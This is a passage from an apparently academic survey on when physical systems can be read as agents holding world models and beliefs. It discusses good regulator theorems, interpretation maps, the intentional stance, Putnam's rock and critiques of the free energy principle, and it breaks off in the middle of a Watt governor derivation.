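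With this regulating set, ψ(Heat) is {1} and ψ(Cool) is {2}, so we can read Heat as the belief that the temperature is 1 and Cool as the belief that it is 2. The beliefs change correctly. If the temperature is 1 and the controller heats, the new temperature must be 2, and the sensor reading puts the controller in Cool. The normative map assigns {1, 2} to both states, so each belief implies that the temperature is acceptable.

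These beliefs can also be false. Suppose someone opens a window, and the temperature drops to 0 while the controller is in Heat. We still read the controller as believing that the temperature is 1. It heats the room to 1, and the sensor reports a temperature below 2, which couldn't have happened if the belief had been true. The controller stays in Heat, and the belief is now correct. The regulating set gives us a standard for error, which covariation alone did not, but which sets qualify depends on what the observer counts as good.

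A doorstop has only one state and one action. If the good set contains the situations in which the door is open, the regulating set contains those in which it is open and will stay open. We can read the doorstop as believing that the situation is in the regulating set. Since situations in that set lead only to others in it, this reading stays consistent even though the belief never changes.

Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial model because the beliefs attributed to the doorstop never change with its internal state. They contrast it with a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects one by one, and whose attributed beliefs would reflect what the detective has found out.

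### Why the model is so cheap

Allowing trivial models lets the theorem cover every good regulator, but it makes having a model a very weak requirement. Any machine in any environment is a good regulator if the good set contains every pair of machine and environment states, because the good set is then also a regulating set. We can interpret such a machine as believing only that the environment is in some state, and if that belief counts as a model, every machine has one.

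The equivalence in the theorem also means that the model doesn't by itself explain why the controller succeeds. Virgo and colleagues write that the two maps are just the regulating set and the good set "in disguise". Once we know that the controller keeps the temperature between 1 and 2, and from which starting points, interpreting it as believing "1" and "2" restates what we know.

Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers must begin by building a model. They hold that the beliefs and goals an observer attributes to a system belong to the observer as much as to the system. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) object that results of this kind are mainly descriptive, because they take a successful regulator as given and don't explain how it arises. Their example is a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple cart whose sensors directly control its motors.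 It may seem to seek light, but no internal model produces its behaviour.

A definition of agency that required a non-trivial model could still use the theorem, but "non-trivial" would then need a definition. Virgo and colleagues don't give one, though they believe there is "much more that can be said" about it.

The obvious definition is that a model is non-trivial if the attributed beliefs differ between states. Both the controller and a doorstop can meet this definition. The controller meets it because we attribute beliefs about different temperatures to Heat and Cool. A doorstop meets it if its state includes its own temperature and we choose a regulating set in which that temperature always matches the room's. We then attribute to a warm doorstop the belief that the room is warm, although its temperature has no effect on the door.

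We could also require the differences to be necessary for success. The controller passes this stricter test, because keeping the temperature between 1 and 2 requires it to heat at 1 and cool at 2, which no machine with a single state could do. The doorstop fails, because it would hold the door just as well if its temperature never changed.

The river bed can pass even this test. Suppose a river alternates between a gentle season, with a stress of 0.15, and a flood season, with a stress of 0.20. The gentle season tightens the gravel and raises its threshold for moving from 0.10 to 0.15, and the flood loosens the gravel and lowers the threshold back to 0.10. In both seasons the stress exceeds the threshold by 0.05, so the same amount of gravel moves.

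An observer could count exactly this amount as good. The pairs (loose, gentle) and (tight, flood) then form a regulating set, and we can read a tightly packed bed as believing that a flood is coming. The bed's changes of state are necessary for its success, because a bed with a fixed threshold would move different amounts in the two seasons.

Nobody would have chosen this good set without first looking at what the river does. A stricter definition of non-triviality therefore doesn't help much unless something also restricts the good set. Virgo and colleagues mention the possibility of limiting it to the states in which the system still exists.

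### Agents that can pursue many goals

The controller's task requires its action to depend on the temperature. The actions of an agent that has to succeed at many different tasks must depend on much more of its environment, and Richens and colleagues prove how much. They use the agent's behaviour to recover the probabilities that actually govern its environment, rather than choosing a set of beliefs that fits the behaviour.

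The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. The agent always knows which state the environment is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the effects of its actions don't change over time. If it performs action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A world-model here is an estimate of these probabilities for every s, a and s′, with a limit on the error. Anyone who has these estimates can predict the consequences of different actions.

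The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.2, for example, and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 40% of the time. Their only assumption about how the agent works is that it doesn't act at random.

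They prove that the agent's behaviour determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose P is 0.5. If the agent is optimal for goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.1, and at depth 5,001 it is at most 0.01. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. At depth 5,001, its error is at most about 0.03. For a rare event with a P of 0.01, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.02 even for an optimal agent. That is twice the event's probability, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about it.

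An observer can extract the agent's model by giving it a series of either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.7, and an agent has to press it ten times. Its goal is for the door to open either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action commits it to one alternative. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has a 35% chance, so an optimal agent chooses "more than 6". When r is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. Because the agent switches at 7, we can infer that the probability is about 7 in 10. An agent that only has to do half as well as an optimal one might switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate is less exact.

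Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

A second theorem covers agents that are optimal only for goals they must achieve in the very next step. Their behaviour puts no limit on any of the environment's transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It makes the same choice whether its two actions succeed 90% and 10% of the time or 51% and 50% of the time. An agent can therefore be optimal without a world-model if it never has to look more than one step ahead.

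*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. Agents may act at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. The paper also shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough for agents that don't act at random. With the same door, an optimal agent prefers aiming for three openings in a row (a chance of 0.343) to aiming for a single failure (0.3), but prefers a single failure to four openings in a row (0.240). These two choices show that the probability that the door opens is between about 0.68 and 0.72.

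The other extension is to agents that can't fully observe their environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which can then achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an optimal agent can wander at random after its first action. It only has to know which alternative is more likely to succeed, but that still depends on the environment's true probabilities. Cifuentes points out that if the goals were about what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

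These theorems assume much more than the ability to regulate. The thermostat has one built-in goal and can't be given another, so neither theorem applies to it. A bacterium can't be given arbitrary sequences of goals either. If we required agents to have world-models because general agents must have them, we would exclude most of the simple systems that a minimal definition is meant to include.

Richens and colleagues also prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world-model, and they say this doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. For example, a vast table could list the right action for every goal and every history. Someone could reconstruct the environment's probabilities by looking up enough either-or goals in the table, but the table would never calculate what an action would lead to. Barzegar and colleagues require an agent to use its model, so even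 an accurate world-model in this sense may not be enough for agency under their definition.

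## When a physical system can be read as holding beliefs

The world-models that Richens and colleagues extract are accurate because they come from agents that succeed in their actual environments. But people often have false beliefs, and someone with a false picture of the world can still reason well from it. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, therefore drop the requirement of accuracy. They ask when we can read the internal states of a physical system as beliefs, and they answer by looking only at how those states change. (The 2025 regulator theorem uses a simpler version of the same idea, with sets of possibilities in place of probabilities.)

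### Interpretation maps

Their standard of good reasoning is Bayes' rule, the formula from the spam filter example. To apply it, an observer supplies a model and an interpretation map. The model consists of some hypotheses about the environment and the probability P(i | h) of receiving input i if hypothesis h is true. The interpretation map ψ assigns each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over the hypotheses. We read ψ(h | x) as how strongly a machine in state x believes h.

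The interpretation is consistent if the following holds whenever input i can take the machine from state x to state x′:

ψ(h | x′) = P(i | h) ψ(h | x) / P(i | x).

Here P(i | x) is the probability that the machine's old belief assigns to input i, calculated by summing P(i | k) ψ(k | x) over all hypotheses k. The condition requires the new state to represent the belief that a Bayesian would reach by updating the old belief on the input. If P(i | x) is zero, the condition does not constrain the new state, because Bayes' rule is undefined for an input that the old belief ruled out.

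In the general version, the environment can change between inputs, as the weather does. The model then gives the probability of each combination of next input and next environmental state. The machine's beliefs are about the environment's current state.

Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine's own dynamics, which we can measure, and not on its real environment. Virgo and colleagues define consistency this way because a system that reasons correctly in one environment might end up in another, where the same inferences lead to false conclusions.

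### Two machines that watch a coin

Suppose a tally machine counts how often a coin lands heads and how often it lands tails. We can read it as estimating the coin's bias, h, which is the probability of heads. If it begins by treating every bias as equally likely, then after a heads and b tails its belief should be proportional to

hᵃ(1 − h)ᵇ,

and the mean of this distribution is (a + 1)/(a + b + 2). After 3 heads and 1 tail, the mean is 4/6, or about 0.67. By Bayes' rule, another head multiplies the distribution by h. That gives exactly the distribution for 4 heads and 1 tail, with a mean of 5/7, or about 0.71. The interpretation is therefore consistent, although the machine only ever adds 1 to a counter.

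A lead machine stores less. It keeps only the number of heads minus the number of tails, k. We can read it as deciding whether the bias is 0.7 or 0.3, starting from even odds. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the lead matters:

ψ(0.7 | k) = 0.7ᵏ / (0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ).

With a lead of 2 heads, the probability that the bias is 0.7 is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. One more head raises it to about 0.93, as Bayes' rule requires.

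Consistency does rule out some interpretations. We can't read the lead machine as estimating the bias the way the tally machine does. After 3 heads and 1 tail its estimate should be 4/6, and after 2 heads and no tails it should be 3/4, but the lead machine is in the same state in both cases.

Many other interpretations are possible. We could equally well read the lead machine as choosing between biases of 0.75 and 0.25, in which case a lead of 2 means it is 90% confident that the bias is 0.75. The tally machine also inherits every interpretation of the lead machine, because its two counts determine the lead. After 3 heads and 1 tail, we can therefore read it either as estimating the bias at about 0.67 or as 84% confident that the bias is 0.7 rather than 0.3. Under these readings, the probability of heads on the next flip is 0.67 and 0.64 respectively. Virgo and colleagues accept that the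 dynamics alone can't determine which interpretation is correct.

An interpretation can also be consistent and badly wrong. If the coin alternates between heads and tails forever, the lead machine's confidence in 0.7 moves back and forth between 50% and 70%. Its model treats the flips as independent, so we can't read it as noticing the pattern.

### How easily a machine gets beliefs

Every machine has at least one consistent interpretation. If the model contains a single hypothesis, we can read every state of the machine as certainty in that hypothesis, and no input will ever change this belief. This is a trivial model, like the doorstop's.

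A finite machine has a non-trivial interpretation only if some of its transitions are impossible. How probable the possible ones are makes no difference. To see why, suppose any input can lead from any state to any other, however improbably. When the machine is in a given state and receives an input it hadn't ruled out, Bayes' rule allows only one new belief. The machine may now be in any of its states, so every state must stand for that same belief, and the machine's beliefs never vary.

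Virgo and colleagues describe this as a fairly strong constraint, which is true for noisy machines, but it excludes hardly any deterministic ones. We can interpret a deterministic machine as if its environment contained a hidden copy of the machine that receives the same inputs, with each state x representing certainty that the copy is in state x. After input i, the copy must be in f(x, i). The machine is also in f(x, i), so its belief has changed correctly. This interpretation is non-trivial for any deterministic machine with more than one state.

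The hidden copy can be something ordinary. For the two-state thermostat, the copy's state amounts to whether the last temperature outside the 19 to 21 degree range was too low or too high, and On stands for the belief that it was too low. For the river bed, the copy's state amounts to the combined effect of past flows on how the gravel is packed. So if we ignore noise, the river bed has consistent and non-trivial beliefs.

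An interpretation is even easier to find if it treats some inputs as ones the machine has ruled out. The thermostat's state doesn't change while the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. Suppose we read the thermostat as certain that the room will always stay in that range. The consistency condition then applies only to inputs that don't change the state, so On and Off can stand for anything. On could be the belief that there is life on Mars, and Off the belief that there isn't. Under this reading, the thermostat changes its mind about Mars when the room gets cold and the heater comes on. The condition permits this because the thermostat was certain the room would never get that cold.

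Virgo and colleagues compare this freedom to the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. They mention several ways to tighten the condition, such as allowing only interpretations under which no input is impossible. That would rule out the beliefs about Mars but not the hidden copy, which is compatible with every input.

### Noise and approximate beliefs

A one-bit memory that stores the result of the last coin flip can be read as certain of that result if it never fails. But real machines make mistakes. If the memory stores the wrong result one time in a million, the consistency condition rules out the natural reading of it as 99.9999% confident. After a head, the memory will occasionally end up in the state for tails, even though a Bayesian who had just seen a head would still be certain of heads. Since either input can now lead to either state, the memory has only trivial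 interpretations.

This result is awkward for a definition of agency. Molecules in a cell jostle one another constantly. If this jostling gives every transition in a bacterium's receptors some small probability at each time step, the bacterium has no non-trivial beliefs, while an idealised river bed without noise has some.

Limited memory causes a similar problem. If the lead machine can't count beyond 10, an eleventh head leaves it in the same state, although Bayes' rule would raise its confidence from 0.9998 to 0.9999.

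One response is to describe systems in less detail. In their later paper on regulators, Virgo and colleagues suggest that their models are probably best understood as interpretations of a system's large-scale "software" level. At that level, a good computer memory never fails. But this description is already an approximation because it leaves out rare failures, so we still need to know how large an error we can ignore.

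Too much tolerance makes the condition empty again. Suppose we allow the attributed probabilities to be wrong by up to 0.01. For any machine with at least two states, we can choose two hypotheses that the inputs give no evidence about. We then assign one hypothesis a probability of 0.50 in half of the states and 0.51 in the rest. Bayes' rule requires this probability to stay constant, and the assigned values never differ by more than 0.01. Every such machine therefore has a non-trivial approximate interpretation, however noisy it is.

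We could avoid this by comparing the size of the errors with how much the beliefs vary. In the last example both are 0.01. In the one-bit memory the beliefs range from almost 0 to almost 1, and the average error is tiny. We have to use the average error because on the rare occasions when the memory fails, its belief is almost completely wrong. But the average depends on how often each input occurs in the real environment, which we could ignore under the exact condition.

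### Actions and goals

Virgo and colleagues call a machine with beliefs but no goals a reasoner. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) extend the approach to agents. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard kind of decision problem in which the environment has a hidden state and the decision-maker receives only partial information about it. Each action can change the state and earns a reward that depends on the state. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The best action depends only on what the decision-maker currently believes about the hidden state, so a solution is a function π* from beliefs to actions.

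We can read a machine with output rule g as solving a POMDP if its interpretation is consistent and, for every state x,

g(x) = π*(ψ(x)).

The machine must always do what would be best if its beliefs were true. Suppose the lead machine also bets on each flip, choosing tails if tails are ahead and heads otherwise, and a correct bet earns a reward of 1. With a lead of 2, it assigns heads a probability of 0.64, so heads is the best bet. Its bets are optimal in every other state too, so we can read it as trying to win.

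The reward exists only in the interpretation, and the machine never receives it. The hidden state needn't physically exist either. Biehl and Virgo even let us interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing its environment, though such actions "remain confined to the interpretation".

They propose calling the pair of a system and a POMDP an agent. The same machine paired with a different POMDP is a different agent, which makes the dependence on description explicit. Every deterministic machine belongs to at least one such pair, because we can read it as knowing the state of its hidden copy and earning a reward for doing whatever a machine in that state does. The doorstop, for example, can be read as having the goal of staying where it is.

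Biehl and Virgo took their inspiration from Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. On the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. On the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed. On the intentional stance, we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett's test for taking the intentional stance towards a system, such as a chess computer, is whether doing so improves our predictions.

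Biehl and Virgo replace this test of prediction with a test of consistency. They assume we already know how the system works physically and ask whether an interpretation is consistent with that knowledge. One advantage is that the result doesn't depend on how good we are at physics. But Dennett's lectern, which fails the test of prediction, passes the test of consistency.

### Judging by behaviour alone

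McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, attribute beliefs and goals to a system without looking inside it. The technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), presents this as the main difference from interpretation maps. The theorist is assumed to know how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment in which this behaviour gives the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. Success in that environment is marked by a signal the system can't observe. If the theorist finds such an environment, they may say that the system believes it is in that environment and is trying to succeed.

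The resulting beliefs can be odd. Suppose the system's first step succeeds 90% of the time and leads to room X, and otherwise leads to room Y, which looks the same. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. An optimal system always chooses B, because a second success is worth nothing to it. We must therefore read it as acting on the belief that it is in Y, even though it is probably in X. It updates its beliefs as if it hadn't yet succeeded, which McGregor and colleagues call value-laden filtering.

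McGregor and colleagues' most important result for a definition of agency is a proof that every deterministic system behaves in the uniquely best way for some goal, so we cannot use this property to tell agents from other deterministic systems. For any such system, we can imagine an environment in which it fails forever if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. Random behaviour is never uniquely best, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that are each just as good. Goals therefore single out exactly the deterministic systems, which they call "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'".

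They don't think it would be very useful to explain an animal's behavior by its conviction that it must do exactly what it does. But their theory can't yet explain why one attribution is better than another. They regard this as a crucial gap, since Dennett's point was that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The theory therefore doesn't pass the explanation test.

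McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can remember and compute. These limits change which behaviour is best. In a simple version of a well-known puzzle, a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail, but tossing a coin at each exit works a quarter of the time, so the best behaviour is random. They show, however, that no attribution changes by value-laden filtering for such a forgetful driver, so their account of belief change doesn't extend to every system with limits.

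### The rock that computes everything

Philosophers have met a similar problem with computation. If we can choose how physical states correspond to the states of a computer, too many things may count as computing. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton (a machine with finitely many states). Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, mentions John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him implements the WordStar word processor.

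Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's proof for a machine that has no inputs and alternates between states A and B:

1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because changing radiation and gravity from elsewhere always affect it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute intervals, and let s₁ to s₇ be the sets of physical states that the rock passes through in each. By step 1, these sets don't overlap.
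3. Let A correspond to being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and B to being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine does.

Chalmers replies that the rock merely happens to go through the right sequence. To implement the machine, it would have to go from A to B reliably, but a small change in the surroundings at 12:01 could have put it in some other state. Most machines also have states they don't enter on a given occasion, and the proof doesn't establish what the rock would do in those states.

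Chalmers then shows that these objections are easy to answer. Suppose a system contains a clock, which goes through its states whatever happens, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Such a system implements every automaton without inputs. He concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind. A wind-up toy could go through the same sequence of states as a person, but it couldn't have responded differently if events had been different.

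Interpretation maps are not vulnerable to Putnam's original trick, because the consistency condition covers every transition the machine could make on any input, not just the ones it makes between 12:00 and 12:07. But Chalmers describes another trick that works for systems with inputs. If a system has a dial and keeps a record of everything it receives, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as the system for the same inputs. Suppose a device outputs 0 whatever number we enter. With a recorder and a dial attached, it implements a machine that checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

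The same trick works for beliefs. A camera that films every coin flip has a different state for every sequence of results. An observer can choose any model and any initial belief, then map each recording to the belief that Bayes' rule gives after those flips. The interpretation is consistent by construction, but the observer did all the reasoning when writing the map.

This suggests limiting what the map can do. Chalmers divides an automaton's state into parts and requires each part to correspond to a separate region of the physical system, with the right causal connections among the regions. Few systems have the structure to implement a complicated automaton of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes further proposals, including one that favours mappings a short program can compute. An online reply to the rock argument, *Refuting Searle’s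 wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, also argues that such examples fail on grounds of computational complexity.

Another proposal, by Anderson and Piccinini, is that a physical state should carry no more information about the course of the computation than the computational state does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock warming in the morning sun. We could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, but the temperature also reveals whether this is the first or second 0 or 1, so the rock doesn't really alternate between two states. A similar rule for beliefs would exclude the camera, whose film shows every earlier belief as well as the current one. It would probably also stop us from reading the tally machine as a lead machine, since the tally shows how many flips there have been.

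Not everyone accepts that what a system would do in other circumstances matters. Chalmers cites Tim Maudlin's worry that cutting a connection a brain isn't currently using should make no difference to its conscious experience. Bishop's rejoinder to Chalmers is titled *Counterfactuals cannot count*. Even if the objection holds for consciousness, it has less force against a definition of agency. Whether a thermostat controls a room's temperature depends on what it would do if the room got colder, even on a day when the temperature doesn't drop.

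### Four choices behind every attribution

Choosing a model and a goal is only part of what an observer does. Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is relative to a frame, start from a definition with four conditions that they take largely from Barandiaran and colleagues. They argue that each condition depends on a choice:

- **Individuality.** An agent has a boundary, but there is often more than one sensible place to draw it. If a learning program uses a neural network, we could count the whole network and its random-number generator as the agent, or just the last few layers. Which policy is best for the agent can depend on this.
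- **Source of action.** A bird flaps its own wings, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not the source of its fall. We can try to capture this difference in a causal model, but the same method may find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.
- **Goals.** We can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. More formally, any behaviour at all is optimal if the reward is always zero. To exclude meaningless goals, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.
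- **Adaptation.** An agent adjusts its behaviour in light of its goals, but we have to decide which changes count as adjustments. They quote Lotfi Zadeh's remark from 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

These arguments are not equally strong. Two different boundaries define two different systems, like the ant and the anthill, so it is unsurprising if the answers differ. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say their case doesn't depend on individuality alone. The argument about causes shows that models can disagree, but one model may be worse because it leaves out something that affects the system.

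The argument about goals is the most convincing, and the results about hidden copies and uniquely best behaviour support it, because they let us assign a goal to every deterministic machine. The argument shows that behaviour can't determine a system's goals without some further principle. It doesn't establish Abel and colleagues' claim that the choice of principle is arbitrary. Fitting a curve to data also requires a principle, yet some principles lead to better predictions than others.

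### Is the observer already an agent?

If attributing beliefs to a system requires an observer, a definition of agency based on such attributions may be circular. Virgo and colleagues write that models are not just a property of a system but "are imposed on it from outside". Whoever imposes them presumably has beliefs and purposes too. If a system is an agent only because an observer interprets it as one, then that observer needs another observer to count as an agent, and so on. The series either continues forever, returns to an earlier observer, or stops at one whose agency the definition doesn't explain.

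A defender can reply that a consistent interpretation only has to exist, and nobody has to carry it out, just as 91 was divisible by 7 before anyone divided it. Virgo and colleagues stress that whether a system admits a particular interpretation has a definite answer, and their later paper adds that the patterns that make the interpretation possible are a real property of the system. Biehl and Virgo describe an algorithm that could even automate the search for an interpretation, by taking a machine as input and trying to find a POMDP that it solves.

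This stops the regress, but it has a serious drawback. If all that matters is that some interpretation exists, the hidden copy makes every deterministic machine an agent. The lead machine looks different from the thermostat with its beliefs about Mars only when someone prefers one interpretation to another, which again requires an observer.

McGregor and colleagues avoid the problem by claiming less. They ask what it takes to treat a system as if it were an agent, which they call "as-if" agency, and leave open whether a true agent must meet further conditions. They think it is worth knowing in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent even if it isn't one. A theory of this kind can take the observer's own agency for granted, but it does not define agency.

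A more promising reply is that something other than an observer selects the interpretation. In a footnote, Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that the wider context could do this, if a designer intended a particular interpretation or evolution selected for it. A designer is another agent, so the thermostat would still depend on somebody else's agency. Natural selection is not an agent, so the regress would end there for the bacterium. But then evolved function would separate the bacterium from the river bed, as it did for theories of representation, and consistent beliefs would be at most an additional requirement.

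The interpretation could also come from the system's actual environment. An observer would then not have to choose a model, but the system could no longer have a wrong model of its world.

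## The free energy principle: whether everything that persists models its surroundings

The free energy principle ties a system's beliefs to its actual environment. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced it in 2006 to describe the brain, and later extended it to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) argues that anything that exists, in the sense of having characteristic states, must look as if it infers what is happening around it. If inferring is enough for modelling, and modelling is enough for agency, then anything that persists is an agent.

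### From a boundary to a belief

The argument sorts all states into four sets. Internal states are inside the thing and external states are outside it, with sensory and active states in between. Of the other three sets, external states directly influence only the sensory states, and internal states directly influence only the active states. In a single cell, for example, the chemistry inside is internal, the surface membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath the membrane are active.

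The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket. This means that once we know the state of the blanket, b, the external states η give us no further information about the internal states μ:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

The best-known version of the argument continues like this:

1. The whole system is in a steady state. It keeps changing, but the probability of finding it in any given combination of states stays the same.
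2. Each blanket state therefore goes with a most likely internal state and with a probability distribution over external states.
3. If we pair these up, we can read the most likely internal state as encoding a belief about the external states.
4. This belief is the one Bayes' rule would give to someone who could see only the blanket, so the system looks as if it reasons correctly.

Free energy measures how well the system is doing. If q is the belief that the internal states encode, then

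F = −ln p(b, μ) + D,

where the first term is larger the more improbable the system's own state is, and D measures how far q is from the correct distribution. D is zero when the belief is correct and positive otherwise. A system in a steady state tends to return to its more probable states after a disturbance. We can redescribe this as lowering its free energy, partly by improving its beliefs and partly by acting so that its sensations fit them. Friston and colleagues call this active inference.

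### A chain of three variables

A very simple system shows how little the pairing in step 3 requires. Let b be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Let η be a times b plus noise, and μ be c times b plus separate noise, each with variance 1. Then b is a Markov blanket, because it is all that η and μ have in common. Their expected values, given b, are

E(η | b) = ab and E(μ | b) = cb.

As long as c is not zero, we can eliminate b:

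E(η | b) = (a/c) E(μ | b).

Suppose a is 2 and c is 0.5. When b is 3, the expected internal state is 1.5 and the expected external state is 6. Whatever the value of b, multiplying the expected internal state by 4 gives the expected external state, so the first "encodes" the second.

A doorstop can meet this condition. Let η be the temperature of the air, b that of the doorstop's surface and μ that of its core, each measured from its average. If the core's temperature varies at all with the surface's, the map exists. If the air's temperature does too, the map can be reversed, so by the same condition the air encodes a belief about the doorstop's core.

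The actual internal state needn't carry much information about η. If c is 0.01, μ is almost pure noise and shares only about 0.00006 bits with η. The map still exists, and it now multiplies the average internal state for a given b by 200. It is exact because it uses that average. If we applied it to the actual internal state, a typical random deviation of 1 would change the estimate of η by 200.

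The beliefs are also correct by construction. Suppose a lamp warms a thermostat's sensor on one day in a hundred. The distribution of room temperatures for a given sensor reading already allows for the lamp, so the lamp never gives the thermostat a false belief. Beliefs can be false under the exact Bayesian interpretations of Virgo and colleagues, because the reasoner's model is separate from the real environment. This separation also means that the interpretations don't require a steady state.

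### Does the argument work?

In this literature, "Markov blanket" sometimes means that inside and outside don't influence each other directly, and sometimes means the conditional independence defined above. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) proves that neither implies the other. In one of its counterexamples, four noisy variables influence one another only in the permitted ways, but the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 when we hold the blanket fixed. They remain correlated because the blanket's present state doesn't reveal its past states, which also affected both sides.

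Biehl and colleagues also refute the central lemma of Friston's 2013 version, in which the internal state itself encodes the belief. They construct systems for which no such belief gives the required description. Even where one does, it can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution, because the lemma requires the difference between them, D, to stay constant as the internal and active states change but doesn't require it to be small.

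Later versions use the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, as in step 3. This avoids the counterexamples, but Biehl and colleagues point out that the most likely internal state is just a function of the blanket state. It is therefore unclear why we should say that the internal states encode the belief, when the blanket predicts the outside at least as well. The chain with c at 0.01 is an extreme case.

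The free energy principle requires a Markov blanket and a restriction on the flows that keep a system out of equilibrium. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, and found that both conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems in this range affect their environments in much the same way as their environments affect them, which is highly unusual for living things.

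Aguilera and colleagues also object to the principle's use of averages. The principle describes the average direction of change over all the occasions when the blanket is in a certain state, but what a particular system does next also depends on how it reached that state. They compare this to the claim that a population's actions maximise its fitness on average, from which we can predict little about what any one organism will do.

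*Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) accepts most of these derivations but denies that they are fatal to the principle. It suggests restating the principle in terms of paths, or whole histories, instead of momentary states. The 2022 paper by Friston and colleagues does this and drops the assumption of a steady state. This is an improvement because, if independent noise affects each part, the absence of direct influence between the internal and external parts does make their histories independent once we know the blanket's whole history.

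To guarantee that internal histories encode beliefs, Friston and colleagues require different blanket histories to lead to different internal histories. This requirement plays the same role as requiring c not to be zero. But it favours a lump of metal whose core responds to every change at its surface over a two-state thermostat, which a definition of agency shouldn't do. The metal meets the requirement more clearly because many different temperature histories produce the same sequence of On and Off in the thermostat.

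Defenders have mostly tried to show that the principle applies widely. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies to the objection that some interesting systems have no Markov blanket. It cites a result that the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the number of variables in a system grows, though only if we allow "soft" blankets that leak a little. Flames and organisms were other possible counterexamples, because their boundaries move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that such criticisms mainly apply to static blankets and proposes blankets that can move. These replies may help the principle as general physics, but they make it less useful for defining agency because, if they succeed, a candle flame has a blanket just as a moth does.

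### The Watt governor

Markov blankets come from statistics, where we use them to identify which variables in a model we can ignore once we know certain others. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, objects that Friston's followers mistake this modelling tool for a feature of the world, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. Which variables form a blanket depends partly on which ones we include in the model.

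Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, had already made a similar point about the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The engine turns a spindle with two weighted arms. When the engine runs too fast, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the steam. When it runs too slowly, the arms drop and open the valve. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous as an example of control without representation or computation.

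Baltieri and colleagues nevertheless describe it as performing active inference. They attribute to it a model in which the observed angle of the arms, ψ, is a hidden state x plus noise, and x returns to a value ψ₀ at rate α, with some noise w:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w.

They then assume that α is very large, so the governor's estimate of x goes almost immediately to ψ₀ and stays there. Apart from a constant, the free energy is now

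F = ½π(ψ − ψ₀)²,

where π is the precision of the observation (one divided by the variance of z). Changing the estimate can't lower F any further, so the governor has to act on the angle. With suitable constants, its rate of action is

−sin(ψ₀)(k/I)(ψ − ψ₀),

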